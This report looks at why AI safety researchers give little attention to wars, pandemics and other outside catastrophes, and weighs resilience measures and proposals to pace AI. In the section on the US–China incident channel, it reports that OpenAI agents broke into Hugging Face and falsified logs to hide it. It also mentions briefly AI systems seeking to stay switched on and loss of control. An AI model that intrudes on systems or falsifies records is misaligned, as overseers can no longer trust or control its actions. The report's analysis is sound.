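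Leading AI researchers know that the other dangers exist. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which compares the risk from AI with the risks from pandemics and nuclear war. The statement uses the comparison to show governments how seriously to take AI, but does not mention that a pandemic could affect how the transition to advanced AI goes.

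Funding is hard to compare across the three fields. The main American programme against the spread of nuclear weapons had a budget of about $2.5 billion in 2024, far more than philanthropists spend on AI safety, but much of that money pays for securing nuclear material and detecting smuggling rather than studying how a war would affect other technologies. Private funding for nuclear work is much smaller, and it shrank when the MacArthur Foundation withdrew. AI companies pay for a lot of safety research but don't publish a separate budget for it. Even exact totals for the three fields would not show how much money goes to work on the connections between them.

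The evidence therefore suggests only that AI researchers study the effect of outside catastrophes on AI much less than they study the dangers of AI itself. It doesn't show that they are unaware of those catastrophes or have wrongly dismissed them.

### Specialised training and separate funders

A machine-learning researcher can complete a doctorate without learning anything about arms control or epidemiology. Expertise can be narrow even within AI. In Field's survey of AI experts, a third of respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. If many AI experts know little about AI safety, they probably don't know much about nuclear strategy either.

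*Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies* argues that mainstream public health also largely leaves out extreme risks, even though pandemics are a public health problem. It calls for closer cooperation with existential risk studies, a small field that treats pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI as one class of problem.

That field's existence is evidence that specialisation isn't a complete explanation, and so is the behaviour of some large funders. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, pays for work on both AI safety and biosecurity, and Longview Philanthropy supports work on both AI and nuclear weapons. Many AI safety researchers have also read Ord's *The Precipice*, which covers all of these dangers. Specialisation probably explains neglect by typical machine-learning researchers better than neglect by the people who set priorities in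 AI safety. A good test would be whether researchers trained in two of these fields study the connections more often, though people who already cared about the connections might have chosen such training.

### Commercial and national races

A company that fears a rival will release a better model next month has little time to plan for a pandemic in ten years. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said people there understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* describes the same pressure between countries. He worries that governments will dismiss loss of control over AI as speculation and treat a rival's supremacy as the more concrete danger, because they know it from centuries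 of wars.

AI races also affect which dangers researchers notice. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 20 of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. People who expect progress to speed up out of public view have a reason to concentrate on the next few years.

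If the race were the main cause of neglect, academics should pay more attention to outside dangers than industry researchers, because they have fewer product deadlines. Nobody appears to have tested this. Field's 2025 survey is only weak, indirect evidence. Academics and industry staff gave fairly similar answers about the danger from AI, but the industry group had only about 18 people, and Field didn't ask them about other dangers. The race could also make researchers more interested in the danger of a war over Taiwan. A company that depends on Taiwanese chips has commercial reasons to think about such a war, although it may think more about its supplies than about safety.

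### Models that hold the rest of the world fixed

Forecasters often assume that nothing dramatic happens outside the system they are studying. This is a sensible way to divide a hard problem. One person can estimate how quickly AI would advance in a peaceful world, while another estimates the chance that the world stays peaceful. But it is a mistake to use the first estimate and forget the second.

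For predicting when AI will arrive, forgetting it makes little difference. Respondents in 2023 gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, assuming no major disruption. If arrival has a constant yearly chance $\lambda$ and a catastrophe that stops research has a constant yearly chance $\mu$, the probability that AI arrives first and within $t$ years is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}\left(1-e^{-(\lambda+\mu)t}\right).$$

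If AI has a 50% chance of arriving within 24 years, its annual rate of arrival, $\lambda$, is about 2.9%. If the annual rate of disabling catastrophes other than AI, $\mu$, is 0.5%, the top of its range, the chance of AI by 2047 falls only from 50% to about 47%.

When the survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date with even odds was 2116, almost seventy years later. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume no major disruption, so Grace and colleagues suggested that respondents might be expecting a disaster. By the same formula, $\mu$ would have to be nearly 3% a year for that to explain the whole gap, about six times the top of the range. It seems more likely that people understood the questions differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that expert surveys often give very different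 results when the wording changes.

But the formula counts only catastrophes that stop research. A war might barely change when advanced AI arrives but put its development under military control, with less testing and more secrecy. A forecast of the arrival date alone would miss that change. Evidence that modellers regularly include events outside AI in their models would weaken this explanation, and a few, including Binder, have done so.

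### The belief that AI will arrive first

If advanced AI arrives soon, there is little time for a war or a pandemic to come first, and some prominent researchers think the danger from AI is very close. Paul Christiano, who works on alignment, warned in September 2026 of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Researchers who hold this view may have reasonably concluded that they can ignore slower dangers.

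Most researchers in the surveys did not believe that advanced AI was imminent. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI (AI better than the best human scientists at research in science and engineering) was "too far away to be worth worrying about". That group should expect more wars and pandemics to come first, so a belief in imminent AI can't explain any neglect of the question among them. In the AI Impacts survey published in 2026, the date with even odds was 2042. At an annual risk of 0.1–0.5%, the chance of a disabling catastrophe from other causes in the roughly 15 years until then is 1.5–7%, which is too large to dismiss without argument.

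Opinions may have changed since those surveys. In the Cybernews survey, 22% of respondents thought AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years, though the survey used a less demanding definition of AGI. If this explanation is right, people who have recently shortened their forecasts should also have lost interest in other dangers. A survey that asked the same people about both subjects could test this. Even if a short forecast is correct, a catastrophe could still happen after AI arrives.

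### Numbness and limited attention

Slovic and Lin think psychic numbing could distort decisions about nuclear weapons. It might also stop researchers from responding to several enormous dangers at once. According to Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), the public struggles to engage with warnings of extinction for other reasons too, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't easily relate the danger to their own lives. They become more concerned when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

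These obstacles don't explain why researchers would neglect only dangers from outside AI. Extinction caused by AI is at least as hard to imagine as a nuclear war, and the median AI researcher gives it a 10% chance. Someone numb to large disasters should also be numb to this one.

A limited capacity for worry would be a better explanation, because people who already worried about AI would have less worry left for anything else. Matthew Sisco, Elke Weber and colleagues (2023) used the pandemic to test the general idea. They found that attention to climate change fell as attention to Covid rose, but that people who worried more about Covid did not worry less about the climate. If AI researchers are similar, they may be able to worry about nuclear war without ever studying it. No study appears to have tested this on AI researchers.

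Limited attention is therefore a more plausible explanation for the neglect than limited worry. It works together with specialised training and competition, which also affect what researchers spend their time on, whatever they worry about outside work.

### The case for a narrow focus

AI researchers may be right to leave the other dangers to other people, because most experts would do much less good if they changed fields. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of an alignment researcher's work does ten units of good in AI safety and would do two in pandemic prevention, while a year of a virologist's work does eight in pandemic prevention and would do one in AI safety. Together they do 18 units of good in their own fields, but would do only three if they swapped jobs.

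AI may also be the larger danger. The organisation 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do the most good, calls the challenges of advanced AI the most pressing problems facing humanity. Its *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* starts from the possibility that AI will replace human labour in the most valuable fields, including research. AI systems could then help build better AI systems, and society might change more in a decade than it previously did in a century. Within a few years, people would have to deal with systems that might have goals of their own, small groups seizing power, and easier access to dangerous weapons. Institutions took about fifty years to get from the first warnings about global warming to the Paris Agreement, so they would probably be too slow.

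The organisation also thinks too few people work on these problems. It cites a 2025 count of 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI, and guesses the true number is a few thousand. By comparison, the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, employs 3,000 to 4,000 people, and the World Health Organization more than 8,000.

The strongest argument is that the risk from AI is larger and more urgent than the others. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. Over the same decade, the range of 0.1–0.5% a year gives a 1–5% chance that a catastrophe from other causes disables society, and most people would survive it. Anyone who accepts Hinton's figure should put AI first. The estimates are shaky, but they would have to change a great deal to reverse the order.

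The comparison of staff numbers is less convincing, because it compares people who work on the worst risks from AI with everyone employed by large organisations, most of whom work on habitats or ordinary disease. The fair comparison is with people trying to prevent nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, who are far fewer. MacAskill's case for giving the first existential catastrophe priority over later setbacks doesn't settle the matter either, because that catastrophe needn't come from AI.

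### What a division of labour can miss

Most AI researchers have good reason to specialise, but specialising works only if the dangers can be studied separately, and some can't. A plan for making AI safe might fail because of a war over Taiwan that the planners had never considered, so even someone who cares only about AI needs to know which outside events would ruin the plan.

Specialists may also assume that somebody else is studying the connection between AI and other global risks. An AI researcher might suppose that defence ministries have thought about what a war would do to AI safety, while officials planning for war might suppose that the AI companies have. Each group could do its own job well and still leave that question unanswered. There is no direct evidence that this happens, but two of the papers above fit the pattern. One describes itself, in 2022, as a first step, and the other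 still asks public health to cooperate with people who study existential risk.

Filling the gap wouldn't require most researchers to change what they do. If 2% of the 1,100 people counted in the field in 2025 studied how wars, pandemics and weak institutions would affect AI, that would be 22 people. The first few people to work on a neglected question usually learn more than the next few to join a crowded one. The work can't be left to virologists and diplomats because it requires knowing a lot about AI, for instance to judge how long a company could safely supervise its systems with half its staff ill.

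### Whether talk of extinction crowds out nearer dangers

Many critics have the opposite complaint, that people hear too much about the end of the world. The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued this in GZERO Media's *The AI risks being ignored* (2026), in the week after Coxon's resignation. He thinks discussion of "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends civilisation, distracts from "p(crisis)", the near certainty that AI will contribute to cyberattacks, biological weapons and market disruption in the short term.

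A GZERO Media column the same week added that AI companies gain from describing their products as all-powerful while they prepare to sell shares, and that earlier panics over printing, radio and television proved mostly unfounded. The commercial motive is real, but it can't explain the median of 10% among researchers, most of whom don't run AI companies. The earlier panics don't settle the matter either, because they weren't about a technology that might design a virus.

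The dangers Bremmer says are neglected also come from AI, so he isn't asking for more attention to natural pandemics or to wars with other causes. But his complaint overlaps with the precondition argument, because a large cyberattack or market crash could weaken governments without threatening extinction.

Earlier critics went further. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. It also cites a *Washington Post* article in which critics made an accusation closer to the one examined here, that people worried about AI were obsessing over one kind of catastrophe and excluding many others.

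*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the steps in the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms, and questions each one. One version of the claim is that the talk increases hype and investment in AI, which then draw attention away from those harms. But ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk, and more investment doesn't necessarily make people care less about biased software. Bengio adds that nobody tells campaigners to stop discussing climate change for the sake of child labour. He thinks people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms should be allies, because both want governments to regulate AI, and that their quarrels mostly help companies that don't want regulation.

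*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim on the public in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then reported how concerned they were about various risks.

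Respondents worried much more about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about it, but no less concerned about present harms. In the University of Zurich's account of the study, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* generalizes from the result, arguing that people should generally assume claims that one worry about AI distracts from another are false.

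The experiments don't fully support that lesson. They are good evidence that a few headlines don't use up the public's capacity for concern. But participants could worry more about one harm without giving anything up, whereas a foundation that spends a million dollars on alignment can't spend the same million on biosecurity. Parliamentary committees also have limited days for hearings, and researchers have limited years to work. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result doesn't settle how institutions set their agendas and distribute money, expertise and regulatory attention.

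The experiments also compared one concern about AI with another, so they don't show whether hearing about AI extinction makes people less interested in nuclear war. Nor were they designed to study AI researchers or funders. A closer test would track grants, hearings and researchers' choices of topic before and after 2023, when warnings about AI became much more prominent. If money and people moved from nuclear or pandemic work to AI, the worry about distraction would be partly right, even though the public's concern had not changed.

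## Measures that help whichever danger comes first

Some protections work against several dangers. A stock of good respirators is useful whether a virus came from an animal market or a terrorist's laboratory, and food that can be produced with little sunlight would help after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption. Such measures make sense when nobody can predict which catastrophe will come first. Most of them would do more to keep people alive than to keep regulators and AI laboratories working.

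### Food without normal sunlight

Nuclear winter could ruin harvests for years, but the world's grain stocks would last only months. In *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), the engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce examined how people could eat in the meantime. Farmers could plant hardy crops closer to the equator and stop feeding grain to animals, which now eat about a third of the world's cereals. Paper mills could turn wood into sugar. Bacteria can make protein from natural gas, and companies already sell the protein as fish feed.

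Florian Jehn and colleagues (2024) simulated seaweed farming after a nuclear war. They found that it could supply the equivalent of 45% of the world's food needs within 9 to 14 months. Much of the seaweed would go to animal feed and biofuel, because it contains too much iodine for people to live on. The main limit was how fast people could build the farms.

All of these foods exist, but nobody has ever increased production of one nearly as fast as would be necessary. The plans also need fuel, rope, working ports and governments that keep trading, all of which might be missing after a nuclear war. Resilient food would still be useful if the sceptics are right that nuclear war would cause little cooling, because a large volcanic eruption could also cause food shortages. Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani estimated in 2022 a one in six chance this century of an eruption as large as Tambora's in 1815,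 which caused crop failures in Europe and North America the following summer.

Denkenberger and Pearce calculated in 2016 that research and planning for such foods would save lives at an expected cost of between $0.20 and $400 each. The range is wide, but even $400 is very cheap. In 2022 Denkenberger and other colleagues estimated an 86% to 99% chance that extra money for resilient food would do more long-term good than extra money for AI safety. That confidence is hard to accept because the inputs were opinions, Denkenberger runs an organisation that works on resilient food, and forecasters now expect advanced AI much sooner, which leaves less time for a nuclear winter to come first.

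### Island refuges

In 2023, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two health researchers in New Zealand, compared 38 island countries to see which could best survive a long loss of sunlight. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu did best. New Zealand normally exports several times as much food as its people eat, so it could lose more than half of its production and still feed them. But it closed its only oil refinery in 2022, and its farms depend on imported diesel and spare parts. Australia has more industry, but it hosts American military facilities that an enemy might attack.

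Islands can also keep out a pandemic if they close their borders in time. In 1918 a ship from Auckland brought influenza to Western Samoa, where it killed about a fifth of the population. American Samoa, less than a hundred miles away, enforced a strict quarantine and had no deaths. This defence would fail against a disease that spread for weeks before anyone noticed it.

A refuge like this could preserve a working democracy, with universities and hospitals, while much of the world recovered. But it would have little influence over AI if a country that leads AI development also survived, because neither New Zealand nor Iceland makes advanced chips or trains leading models.

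### Protection from unknown pathogens

Scientists have to identify a pathogen before they can make a vaccine, but a good filter removes particles from the air whatever they contain. Reusable rubber respirators cost roughly $30 and last for years, so a government could equip 50 million essential workers for about $1.5 billion. Food, water and electricity supplies would continue if those workers felt safe enough to go to work.

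Tight-fitting respirators perform very well in laboratory tests, but the evidence from daily life is weaker. In a trial in Bangladesh, villages where researchers promoted surgical masks had 11% fewer symptomatic Covid infections than other villages, but only about four in ten people there wore masks properly. The trial therefore can't show how well a better device would protect a trained worker in a much deadlier pandemic. Stockpiles also need replenishing after use. The United States gave out about 85 million respirators during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had replaced few of them by the time Covid arrived.

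Wastewater monitoring can provide earlier warning of an outbreak. In 2022, British laboratories found poliovirus in London's sewage before it had paralysed anyone there, and the health service offered a booster to every child in the city aged one to nine. The laboratories knew which virus to look for. Finding an unknown one requires sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which costs more because any one virus makes up a tiny part of it. The money is also unreliable. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting funding for the American monitoring system from about $125 million a year to $25 million.

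Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps can clean the air in shared rooms. Ewan Eadie and colleagues (2022) found that far-ultraviolet lamps, whose light barely penetrates skin, removed more than 90% of the airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber. The light should damage mirror bacteria too, because its effect doesn't depend on which way their DNA twists. During a measles epidemic near Philadelphia in 1941, 13% of the susceptible pupils in classrooms with ultraviolet lamps caught the disease, compared with 54% in classrooms without them. Later school trials were disappointing, probably because children infected each other elsewhere, such as on school buses. Clean air would also reduce colds and influenza, so cities would benefit even without a pandemic.

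### Hotlines and launch notices

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took many hours to arrive. The two governments opened a direct link the following year. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, Washington used the link to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards the ship. Since 1988 the two governments have also agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches.

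Measures such as launch notices and calls between defence ministers cost almost nothing compared with the weapons they concern. Their value is hard to measure, because nobody knows which crises would have become wars without them. They can also fail for ordinary reasons. Norway told Russia about a research rocket before launching it in January 1995, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, and Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take his American counterpart's call.

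### Electricity and communications

Nearly every other measure needs electricity. A solar storm in 1989 cut off power to six million people in Quebec for about nine hours, and the utility then spent more than a billion Canadian dollars on equipment to protect its grid. The grid withstood a severe storm in May 2024, although that storm was weaker than the 1989 storm. Other countries could install similar equipment and keep spare large transformers, which can take years to be delivered.

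When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, engineers restored most of it by the next morning, partly with electricity from France and Morocco. After a nuclear war or a worldwide cyberattack, neighbouring countries might have none to send. Grid operators would then have to restart the grid from a few power stations that can start without outside electricity, and coordinate the work after most mobile phone masts had run out of battery power. Shortwave radio is a useful and inexpensive backup because it can reach other continents without cables or satellites.

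More reliable electricity would also keep AI data centres running. That is an advantage if the AI is helping with the recovery, but people who had lost control of an AI system might want to cut off its power.

### Archives

Archiving today's AI safety research would be a fairly cheap way to address MacAskill's concern that survivors of a catastrophe would lose it. In 2020 the software company GitHub stored 21 terabytes of public code on film in a disused mine in Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic, with a guide that people can read without a computer. That archive predates most research on controlling large language models, so preserving AI safety research would require a newer one, with copies on several continents.

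The nearby seed vault shows that a distant copy can work. An agricultural research centre lost access to its seed bank in Aleppo during the Syrian war, and in 2015 it withdrew duplicates from Svalbard to rebuild the collection elsewhere. But technical knowledge is harder to preserve than seeds, because written records can leave out something essential. American engineers had records from the 1980s on making Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, yet spent years failing to reproduce it. The original process had depended on an impurity that nobody had known was important. An archive of AI safety research should therefore include failed experiments and recorded interviews as well as papers. Archivists could store only safety methods to avoid helping survivors build powerful AI before they could control it, though some of those methods also make AI more capable.

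### The AI incident channel

The idea of an emergency line for AI goes back at least to American and Chinese talks near San Francisco in 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that a follow-up meeting in Switzerland went badly in 2024. Chinese officials treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. In the spring of 2026, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments, and officials began to discuss an emergency line again.

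In September the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical, and neither defines what counts as an incident.

The planned channel between the US and China for AI incidents might lower the risk of war as well as the risk from AI. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be likely to prompt the countries to use it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed, expected the channel to concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A quick explanation could then stop the victim from mistaking the accident for an act of war.

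For this to work, each government must first hear about incidents from its own companies. Triolo said both governments would need domestic reporting rules, and then a shared threshold for telling each other. Companies may not learn of an incident in time. As VOA notes, the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The other government also has to believe the explanation, and a government that had ordered an attack would have good reason to call it an accident.

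Progress since October has been mostly verbal. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports a November speech in which the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were "establishing" the channel. He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement is broader than the 2024 commitment, which covered only nuclear weapons, but Bessent described no way to check that either side was keeping it.

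Three days before the summit, the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips. China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), though Xi still called for coordination on AI safety. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel that the September summit may already have achieved nearly as much as the relationship allows. The channel is still worth having because it requires so little of either government, but it deserves little weight in estimates of the risk until the two governments have tested it.

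### Proposals to pace AI

Several proposals would slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and that democratic countries coordinate limits on the rate of progress and then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

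Anthropic has since let evaluators in. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved staff to security work. It will wait 14 days before using any new leading model to improve future ones. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

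Amodei's second essay on pacing, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law that would bind all the leading companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the law's five parts. Companies would assess risks whenever they began training or using a new leading model, and regulators could block a model that was too dangerous. Outside evaluators would work in every leading company. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except in safety work. Regulators could also stop models from passing certain levels of capability until safety had improved to match, though the essay sets no levels.

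Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI. Six 14-day waits would then total 84 days, so the voluntary version would make very little difference. The proposed law would make a substantial difference because its waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei originally wanted.

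Enforcement is also in doubt. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that companies could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without being candid, and that they are giving evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and for proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each new threshold. It suggests defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easier to measure than danger, but two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in what they can do or try to do.

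A much stricter plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), calls for a halt led by the United States and China that might last for decades. It would ban training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ computing operations, fewer than some existing models required, and monitor those above $10^{22}$. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 powerful AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues think the halt would also reduce geopolitical instability and the misuse of AI, but admit that the political will doesn't exist. Amodei calls even a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

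### What slowing down costs

Slower AI development would give governments time to write rules and might make rivals less afraid of suddenly falling behind. It would also leave humanity exposed to wars and pandemics for longer, as in the timing models.

At a yearly hazard of 0.1–0.5%, the chance of a disabling catastrophe during a two-year delay is 0.2–1%. Using the invented chances of handling AI well, 80% for an intact society and 40% for a damaged one, this risk lowers the overall chance of success by at most 0.4 percentage points, so even a small improvement in safety would justify the delay. Over twenty years, the chance of catastrophe is 2–9.5%, which lowers the overall chance of success by 0.8–3.8 points. At the higher hazard, an intact society's chance of handling AI well would have to rise from 80% to about 84% to offset this. Extinction from other causes, at the rate derived from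 Ord's figures, would lower the overall chance by roughly another point.

A long halt could also raise or lower the hazard. If inspections built trust between the United States and China and halved the higher rate, the twenty-year risk would fall from 3.8 percentage points to about 2. If suspicions of cheating doubled that rate, the risk would rise to about 7 points. The second possibility is serious because the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose includes disrupting forbidden projects if necessary.

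Resilience makes it less dangerous to delay advanced AI. Suppose an intact society has an 80% chance of handling AI well, and a society damaged by a catastrophe has a 40% chance. If better food supplies, communications and archives raised the damaged society's chance to 60%, each disabling catastrophe would lower the chance of success by 20 percentage points instead of 40, which would halve the expected loss from waiting. People who want AI to go slowly therefore have an additional reason to support these measures.

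### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Dangers it covers | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Resilient food | Nuclear winter, large eruptions, asteroid impacts, several failed harvests at once | Good for individual foods, weak for rapid expansion |
| Island refuges | Pandemics, nuclear winter | Good for early border closures, models only for nuclear winter |
| Respirators and air disinfection | Airborne disease from any source | Strong in laboratories, mixed in daily life |
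| Wastewater monitoring | Outbreaks from any source | Good for known viruses, limited for unknown ones |
| Hotlines and launch notices | War through error or misunderstanding | A few historical cases |
| Backup for grids and communications | Solar storms, cyberattacks, war damage | Good for regional blackouts, none for a worldwide one |
| Archives | Any collapse with survivors | Success with seeds, little evidence for complex skills |
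| US–China AI channel | AI accidents, war | Precedents only |
| Pacing AI | Loss of control, misuse, rivalry over AI | Arguments and early voluntary steps |

### Whether resilience is too diffuse to fund

A funder might object that almost anything can count as resilience, from bridges to school meals. Nobody can say when a society has become resilient enough, whereas a vaccine programme has a target and a deadline. If no catastrophe comes, nobody can tell whether the money did any good. Responsibility is also spread over so many ministries that each can leave the work to another. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* argues in its foreword that governments can't deal with climate change, weapons and military AI in isolation, but such calls for a broad approach don't help a finance minister decide what to fund.

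Funders can pay for specific resilience measures, such as a stock of respirators, a pilot plant that turns wood into sugar, or an exercise in restarting the grid without outside power. They can check whether each one works before a disaster.

A measure that covers several dangers can also prevent more harm overall, even if it is less effective against each. Suppose three equally harmful catastrophes each have a 0.1% chance of happening in a given year. A specialised measure prevents 60% of the harm from one of them, while a general measure that costs the same prevents 30% of the harm from all three. The general measure then prevents 50% more harm. If it prevented only 15% of the harm from each, the specialised measure would be better. The objection therefore holds for programmes so broad that they barely help with anything, but not for respirators, which work against nearly every airborne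 disease.

Short AI timelines are a reason to start with the measures that could be ready soonest. A government can buy respirators or test a hotline within a year, but protecting a national grid could take so long that, on some forecasts, advanced AI would arrive first.
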